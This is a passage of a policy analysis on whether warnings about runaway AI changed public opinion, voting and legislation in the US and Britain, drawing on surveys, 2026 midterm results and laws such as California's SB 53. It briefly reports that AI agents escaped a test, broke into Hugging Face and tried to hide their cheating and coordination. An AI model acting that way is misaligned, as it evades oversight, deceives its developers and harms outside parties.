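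This is probably the most useful finding for people who write about AI risk, but it comes from some of the weakest evidence. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it didn't assign them to scripts at random. The August script also differed in other ways, admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could other news from the two or three weeks between the rounds. Focus group members also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the rest.

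The film references are hard to interpret for a similar reason. August's participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. The break-in may have reminded them of these, or the script may have, since it had just mentioned science fiction.

A true story can also lead people to conclusions it doesn't support. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can escape a test and attack an outside company, but not that AI will improve itself explosively or that a later system would want to kill anyone. A listener whom the break-in frightens into expecting human extinction got most of that argument from somewhere else, quite possibly from *The Terminator*.

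Conservatives and liberals had different doubts about the remedies. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. A campaigner could answer the conservatives by naming a specific measure, but would also need to tell the liberals who would enforce it.

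### Ranking messages without measuring their effect

In the survey that critics of extinction talk cite most readily, existential risk was rated the least likely of six themes to prompt action. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first and children second.

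The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages. The two picks establish the order of five of the six possible pairs in each question. For example, if someone shown messages about jobs, extinction, children and weapons picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least, only the order of children and weapons remains unknown.

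The simplest way to score the answers is to subtract "least" picks from "most" picks. Suppose a pollster puts the same four messages to 100 people:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

The scores only compare the four messages with each other, so they would be the same whether all four persuaded people to sign petitions or none did. Everyone has to pick a best and a worst message, so the scores always add up to zero and at least one has to be negative. A score of −35 therefore doesn't mean that a message puts people off. To test for that, the pollster would have to include a group that saw no message, or ask people's opinions before and after they read one.

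MaxDiff is a good method for ranking messages because it forces people to choose between them, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks. Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, so its place in the order should be reliable. The ranking of themes is less reliable because each theme has only three messages, and one weak message can pull down the average. Mental health ranked lower because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though nobody knows by how much.

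In the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the weakest or second weakest theme in most demographic groups, and ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary overstates this by describing it as the weakest in every group.

Even the most compelling of the 18 messages may lead people to retrain rather than write to Congress. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and they tended to think that it was up to them to retrain.

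A trial registered in June by Bottan and Preuss (2026), *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, may provide better evidence on the effect of messages about jobs. Of a planned 1,500 participants, some watch a video on how technology replaces workers, others watch one on how it makes workers more productive, and a control group learns about an unrelated theorem in economics. The outcomes include support for regulating AI, but the registration has no results yet.

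Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, proposed research into the "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it, in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and scored how willing each harm made them to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, reports that environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

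More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a tougher test than asking what they might do. But that figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show whether readers of the environmental text signed more often than readers of the extinction text. If the trial kept the eight conditions in Manifund's version of the plan, each had about 430 people. With groups that small, the trial could reliably detect only differences in signing of at least eight or nine percentage points. The score of 14 puts extinction far behind the environment on an index, but it isn't the percentage of people who acted, and it doesn't mean that the extinction text had a seventh of the effect.

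Jobs came first in the American test and in the middle of the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, and the two countries may also differ. Extinction came last in both, even though the tests used different methods, wording and participants. This is the best evidence that extinction is a poor way to open a petition. However, both tests took place before the Hugging Face break-in, and the August focus groups suggest that a real incident could raise extinction's ranking.

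### Does a closer danger win more support?

Trippenbach and colleagues think jobs and children do better than catastrophe because they feel close to people's lives. It may be possible to make catastrophe feel close too. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to do this for other subjects. People describe their circumstances, and the system starts a story in which a national problem affects them personally. They then continue the story, and an AI model suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

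The researchers ran two preregistered experiments. In one, with 1,007 people, the personalized story described a 14-month wait for the participant's appointment with a specialist, caused by cuts to medical training. In the other, with 894 people, it described a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's day. In each experiment, some people instead read a story by an expert, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects of the personalized stories in standard deviations.

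| Effect of the personalized story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both problems came to feel closer by about the same amount, but support for acting on them rose a lot for satellites and hardly at all for science funding. So making a problem feel closer can help win support for action, but doesn't guarantee it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger shift on satellites because the subject is less polarized. They also changed the policy questions between the experiments, so better measurement may explain part of the difference.

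Runaway AI is like the satellite case in that few people have experienced anything similar, and in both experiments people who knew less about a subject were generally swayed more. It differs in that most Americans already want AI rules. A personalized account of an AI catastrophe might therefore make the danger feel much closer but change few opinions about policy, though nobody seems to have tested this.

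### Changing minds and getting signatures

Sorting the results by outcome shows how little of the evidence about the runaway story itself concerns action:

| Test | Concern about AI | Support for rules | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Average risk estimate up 6 points | "Global priority" up from 93% to 96% | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | Worse view of AI's effect on society | Not measured, but less trust in safety testing | Not measured |
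| Mock news articles, 2024 | Large increase | Small increase | Not measured |
| Fearful and hopeful messages | Fear worked best | Hope worked best, except for a pause | Both made people readier to seek information |
| Engagious | Higher after a real incident | Present with or without fear | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Extinction last of six themes |
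| Social Change Lab | Not reported | Over a quarter signed a petition | Extinction lowest on the index |

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no sign that messages that change opinions also produce signatures. They had 14,779 British adults chat with AI models, which in most cases tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website and enter a name and an email address.

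The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that most changed people's opinions of a petition weren't the ones that got the most people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These correlations are based on only 15 and eight versions of the conversation, so a moderate link could still exist. The 95% confidence interval for the first is about −0.5 to 0.5.

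Having the models focus on information about the issue was among the best approaches for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine every approach raised it by 23.7. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had opposed the petition or been unsure about it, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had supported it from the start.

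None of the petitions concerned AI, and the participants were paid to stay in the conversation. Still, the distinction matters for AI safety rules, which a large majority supports but few people act on. An article that explains recursive self-improvement to doubters may change some minds but produce hardly any letters. A campaigner who wants letters might do better to find people who already support a testing law and help them write. Those supporters may not need the runaway story, unless it makes them angry enough to start writing.

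Hackenburg and colleagues also show what a proper test of the story would require. Researchers could randomly assign people to a runaway story, an account of a real incident, an article about jobs or no message, then offer everyone the same petition for a specific safety rule. If about a quarter would sign without any message, detecting a three-percentage-point difference between any two groups would take about 3,400 people per group, or 13,600 in total, slightly fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

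## How much public worry weighs in politics

A legislator can ignore what 70% of voters want and still win re-election if hardly any of them vote on that issue. Imagine a district with 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favour mandatory testing of AI and 30,000 oppose it. If 1% of each group votes on this issue alone, a legislator who backs testing gains 700 votes and loses 300. An industry group whose advertising can take 1,000 votes from that legislator outweighs the net gain of 400. If the issue becomes more salient and 3% of each group votes on it, the net gain rises to 1,200 and backing testing becomes the safer choice, even though opinion hasn't changed.

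Trippenbach and colleagues drew on research that similarly concluded that institutions and organized interests mostly determine policy on issues the public ranks low. They expected the technology lobby to win by default in the United States, much as the cryptocurrency lobby had, unless campaigners could make AI matter more to voters.

### Low rankings and few searches

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of that paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But these categories overlap. Someone who expects AI to take their job may well choose "unemployment", so the ranking understates how much AI contributes to people's worries.

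Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, and after Britain's AI safety summit that November. This suggests that the statements didn't send large numbers of people looking for more information. It is weak evidence about fear, because frightened people may not search for anything, or may type "will AI kill us" instead.

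### Why parties had left AI alone

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to explain why parties weren't fighting over AI. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how the statements changed those shares, in percentage points.

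| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made more people want intervention, but no more of them were willing to sign. It also gave them no clear idea of what to ask for, since all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts.

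Battiston and colleagues think these results explain why politicians hesitated. Parties look for issues that divide voters into firm camps, but the statements tended to weaken people's existing views. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. A party that campaigned on AI would therefore have had trouble building a firm base of supporters on the issue.

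The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because the pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a worried campaigner would say, had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Willingness also overstates how many people sign. Only about 3% of participants did, and the researchers couldn't trace those signatures to particular statements. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

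The statements were about jobs and the economy, so the experiment can't show how voters would respond to a politician who warned of runaway AI. It also took place before AI became an election issue.

### Disliked, but rarely ranked first

By spring 2026, Americans disliked AI about as much as they disliked their politicians. In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Angelo (2026) noted that only Iran and the Democrats had worse net ratings. Yet when the pollsters asked the same voters for the most important issue facing the country, AI wasn't among the nine options, and only 1% volunteered an issue that wasn't listed.

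Senior congressional staff had the same impression of voters' priorities. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports a spring survey in which they picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. In July, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported what registered voters themselves most wanted candidates to discuss. NBC News asked about the most important issue again in October, this time including AI data centres as an answer, and the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes.

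| Who answered, and when | Chose AI or data centres | Chose the leading issue |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff, spring (three choices) | 6% | 93%, inflation and the cost of living |
| Voters, July (in their own words) | Under 4% | 29%, the economy |
| Voters, October (one choice) | 3% | Cost of living |
| Voters, after the election | 1% | Not reported |

In late October, Saad (2026) likewise reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

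CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, which seems to contradict the issue rankings. Both results can be true, because a voter can call prices, healthcare and data centres all major factors but can name only one as the most important. Many voters had data centres in mind but very few put them first, and a legislator deciding which voters to risk offending needs to know both.

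### An issue without an owner

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In March, according to NBC News' *Poll*, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at dealing with it, 19% chose Democrats, 33% thought neither party was good at it, and 24% saw no difference. In July, 51% of adults told Daniller and colleagues that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of 12 policy areas, compared with 33% for the budget deficit.

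Fox News reported in April that 51% of voters chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans. Although nearly everyone picked a side, the five-point gap was still within the margin of error.

Views on AI regulation still differed by party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a spring survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was large, though it was the smallest of the eight. One of the researchers pointed out that when neither party has claimed an issue, the first to do so stands to gain. Both parties can also avoid such an issue without losing supporters to the other.

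### The building down the road

Opposition to data centres tied a diffuse worry about AI to specific places. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people about new data centres in their area in February–March 2026 and again in June–July.

| Group | Opposed in spring | Opposed in summer |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 61% |
| Strongly opposed | 31% | 44% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% |
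| Aged 65 and over | 41% | 57% |

The change is real, since opposition rose by about as much among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Nearly all of the increase was in strong opposition, the kind most likely to bring people to a council meeting. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country didn't rise, so a growing fear of AI in general can't easily explain why people turned against the buildings.

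On 3 November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests on measures related to data centres (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. The result is remarkable even though the contests weren't a random sample of American towns. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a project.

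It is harder to judge how much the issue helped one party over the other. Democrats won control of Congress. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned on tough positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters in an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

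Democrats would probably have done well even without the data centre issue, because the president was unpopular. CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Despite its title, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had adopted the same position, which left Democrats no contrast to draw. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue. Opposing a data centre was popular, but there is little sign that it won many votes from the other party.

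### What the industry's money bought

Most of the campaign money focused on AI came from two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its supporters include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Public First supports candidates who favour safety rules.

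The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to figures from The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that on one race, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost that race, the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, in June. He said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", but other legislators may have paid more attention to his defeat.

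In the general election, AI super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into close races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

The advertisements suggest that the networks' strategists didn't expect to win voters over by talking about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A voter could watch either ad without learning that AI policy was at stake.

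Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost in November, as did their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. So many other Republicans also lost that Public First went too far in calling the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Money also tends to matter most when few people are paying attention, as in a primary or the drafting of a bill, and many people were paying attention in November.

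### Jobs, bills, children and control

Fear for jobs was widespread and growing before 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Fewer people feared for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

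Worry about jobs had also already led to protests. Angelo recalls that fear of replacement by AI contributed to the long Hollywood strikes of 2023, and that nurses in California protested against "untested" AI a year later. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who were frightened for their careers, but he admitted he didn't think there was yet a robust set of policies to help them.

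Electricity bills worried fewer people. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 26% weren't sure. But people get a bill every month, and a county board can vote on the data centre they blame for it. *Reason*, which favours data centres, describes electricity prices as voters' main objection to them. If so, some of the people who ranked the cost of living first were also thinking of data centres. Concern about AI's environmental impact had also grown over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

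In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% of respondents expected AI to harm children's safety online and 58% expected it to harm employment. Only privacy ranked worse, at 69%. Republicans and Democrats were nine points apart on children's safety and 16 on jobs, so a bill to protect children should attract support from both parties more easily than one to protect jobs. However, there is little evidence that the issue affected how people voted in November.

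Loss of control is the hardest worry to isolate because the phrase has two meanings. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control, which could mean preventing a machine from escaping. The voters Mamo met were angry that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". They meant control over their own lives, which even a perfectly obedient AI could take away if a distant company owned it. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard something similar in focus groups, where people called data centres "soulless" buildings in which "nobody actually works".

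### A story that arrived late

The order of events suggests that worries were already rising when the runaway story spread. Fear for jobs had climbed by March 2026, and Annenberg's second survey on data centres ended seven weeks before the Coxon thread. When YouGov repeated its question about extinction in spring 2026, concern was no higher than it had been three years earlier.

The thread also had no visible effect on the rankings of voters' concerns. Under 4% of voters named AI in response to an open question in July, and 3% chose "AI data centers" from a list in October. The comparison is rough because the question formats differed, and someone terrified of superintelligence might not have recognized "AI data centers" as matching their concern. But if extinction had become the top concern of tens of millions of people in September, the October results should have shown some trace of it.

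The story could still have made existing anger stronger. Persily thought that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres, and that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced those anxieties. Responses to the AI Policy Institute's questions about local bans also suggest this, since support for a ban fell when the alternative included safety, security and worker protections. Some opponents evidently wanted rules for AI and saw a ban as the nearest substitute. But the institute offered the protections as a package, so the result doesn't show which people feared a runaway machine and which feared for their jobs.

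Which laws can satisfy angry voters depends on what they are angry about. A county that bans data centres may only send them to the next county, and the ban does not make the companies test their models. Buchanan's respondents did want Democrats to crack down on AI companies, alongside health insurers and drug makers, so there is some public support for doing more. But a legislator could calm many of the voters who are angry about data centres by protecting their electricity bills, without passing any rules on AI safety.

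## How the stories reached governments and what changed there

A story about runaway AI can reach a government through voters who press their representatives to act. It can also reach officials directly, when a minister reads an essay, an adviser writes a briefing or an advocacy group drafts a bill. The direct route has probably mattered more, since hardly any voters rank AI as their top issue. California's legislature, for example, passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in August 2024, when AI barely figured in American elections.

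The two routes leave different evidence. A politician who responds to voters usually addresses their complaints, such as those about electricity bills and jobs. One who responds to advisers is more likely to use specialists' terms, such as "frontier model" for the most capable models at the time, and to have a list of organizations that helped with the draft.

### A test for influence

Almost every AI law since 2023 came after some warning about runaway AI, so the order of events alone proves little. A better test has four conditions:

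- Timing: the story reached the decision-makers before they decided.
- Wording: its terms appear in the documents they produced.
- Testimony: people who took part credit the story.
- Rivals: no other cause explains the decision as well.

Wording can exaggerate or hide the influence of these stories. A senator who wants to stop data centres for other reasons may quote a warning about extinction because it helps the case, while a drafter who fears superintelligence may write "loss of control" because it sounds more sober. Testimony is also of limited use, since few politicians would admit that a blog post changed their minds. The most important condition is therefore ruling out other causes, which is partly a matter of opinion.

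A measure can also pass the test without addressing an intelligence explosion. Fear of self-improving AI could easily lead to a law about bioweapons, so the text of each measure matters as well as its origins.

### Britain in 2023

On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a white paper in which it promised a "pro-innovation" approach and left AI to existing regulators. By late May the government's tone had changed. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and their joint statement listed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

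Price notes that people in both the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk before the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

The clearest sign that these stories reached government directly is the appointment of Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In June 2023 the UK government chose him to lead a new taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million to spend. Two months earlier he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Few writers of stories about runaway AI have gone on to run a government body that deals with the subject.

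In a speech on 26 October, Sunak raised the possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely and linked it to superintelligence. He called this unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it. The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked on codebreaking. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns and mentioned the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions. It imposed no binding duties and didn't mention recursive self-improvement.

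The timing, wording and testimony all support the view that the warnings influenced Britain's change of policy. They explain why Sunak focused his AI summit on the safety of frontier models rather than on jobs or copyright, although he heard some of them from company heads who had commercial interests as well as fears. There are other good explanations for why he wanted an AI summit at all, since ChatGPT had made the subject fashionable and he was looking for a field in which Britain could lead after Brexit, but they don't explain the focus on safety.

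The taskforce became a lasting institution, the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, in some cases before release. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Governments at Bletchley also backed a regular scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. The institute and the report could help officials notice an intelligence explosion but have no power to stop one.

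### Officials with other worries

Some officials who came to favour regulation in 2023 had not been thinking about superintelligence. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in spring 2023, after its release.

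| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Want government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The officials mostly worried about things that were already happening. Eighty-three percent expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 59% more political polarization. The policies they liked best were stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers (76%), though 72% wanted rules to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

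The second wave ran in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. The officials' worries fit ChatGPT better than they fit the stories, although the timing is consistent with the stories having changed officials' minds. Hatz and colleagues also point to ChatGPT but concede that other events that year could have contributed.

Local officials may be easier to influence directly than the rise in support suggests. More than half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and poorly informed people tend to rely on whoever offers to brief them. But 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. They answered before companies began asking so many of them for permission to build data centres.

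### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, nine months after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. The center's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California means that it helped propose and promote the bill.

SB 1047 would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a powerful model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed it. SB 1047 would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the analysis records his view that rules must rest on empirical evidence and adapt as the technology changes.

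SB 1047 is probably the best American example of the direct route. People who had publicly warned of extinction helped write the bill to address that danger, without widespread demand from voters. But the route guarantees little, since the governor's veto was enough to stop the bill.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Yet the group's final report, published in June 2025, listed "loss of control" as a risk for which evidence was growing, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Before the signing, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* pointed out that the bill would make California the first American state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI.

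SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

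The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

- helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

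These definitions don't mention "superintelligence" or "self-improvement", but one duty covers a scenario much like the plot of *AI 2027*. Large developers must assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a company, with models the public had never used, so a law that applied only at release could fail to cover it.

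It is harder to say whether the story led to that duty. The Senate analysis lists 48 supporters of SB 53, including the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. But the list also includes labour unions, children's advocates and the University of California, and the bill's sponsors traced the duty to the governor's expert group. By then, people could use the term "loss of control" without believing in an intelligence explosion. Making that possible may be the most the story achieved here, and it was enough to get the risk into a law.

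Amendments had weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. As far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 killed and injured nobody, so it wouldn't count as a loss of control under the law.

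Another category might cover it, since the law also lists a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination. But the deception must also have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and lawyers could argue at length about whether it did.

### New York follows

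New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and AI super PACs later spent millions to defeat or defend Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees them.

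The RAISE Act covers severe harms from frontier models in general, so self-improving AI matters only as one possible cause of such harm. California's SB 53 is also a strong alternative explanation for the act's final form. By December 2025, New York's governor could sign such a law because California already had one, regardless of her views on superintelligence.

In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published later by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote a similar law in Illinois, ask AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent checks. None of their laws goes that far. They made the request after new reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which explains the timing well, but the pause letter had already asked for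 much the same in 2023.

### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

Before JD Vance encountered *AI 2027*, he warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), in which the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo. Soon afterwards, Douthat interviewed JD Vance in Rome and asked how much the downsides of AI worried him. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance replied, according to the machine-made transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. He also said he was worried about "this stuff".

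The rest of his answer suggests that the story had not replaced his own views. He expected AI to change the economy fairly slowly and make most workers more productive, much as cash machines changed bank tellers' work without abolishing it. He worried most about teenagers who form relationships with chatbots. He also imagined a world with no cybersecurity, where nobody could trust that their bank account was safe.

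Vance said, when asked, that he didn't know whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause. He thought the American government was poorly equipped to give moral leadership on AI and hoped the Pope would provide it.

This case has the best testimony of any in this period, because Vice President Vance said on the record that he had read the scenario, but no policy decision has been linked to it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months later, promised to remove red tape and win the race for AI dominance. It also called for research into controlling AI systems, but nobody has shown that this came from Vance or his reading.

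Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports that Vance later told the radio host Glenn Beck that the United States had to keep its lead over China. But in September 2026 he said he saw "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts this remark with his administration's support for deregulation and data centres. His unease, however, was about people treating AI as a person, not about a machine that improves itself.

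### June 2026: an order and a recall

A year after Vance spoke in Paris, the Trump administration acted on advanced AI in ways that would have seemed unlikely at the time. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

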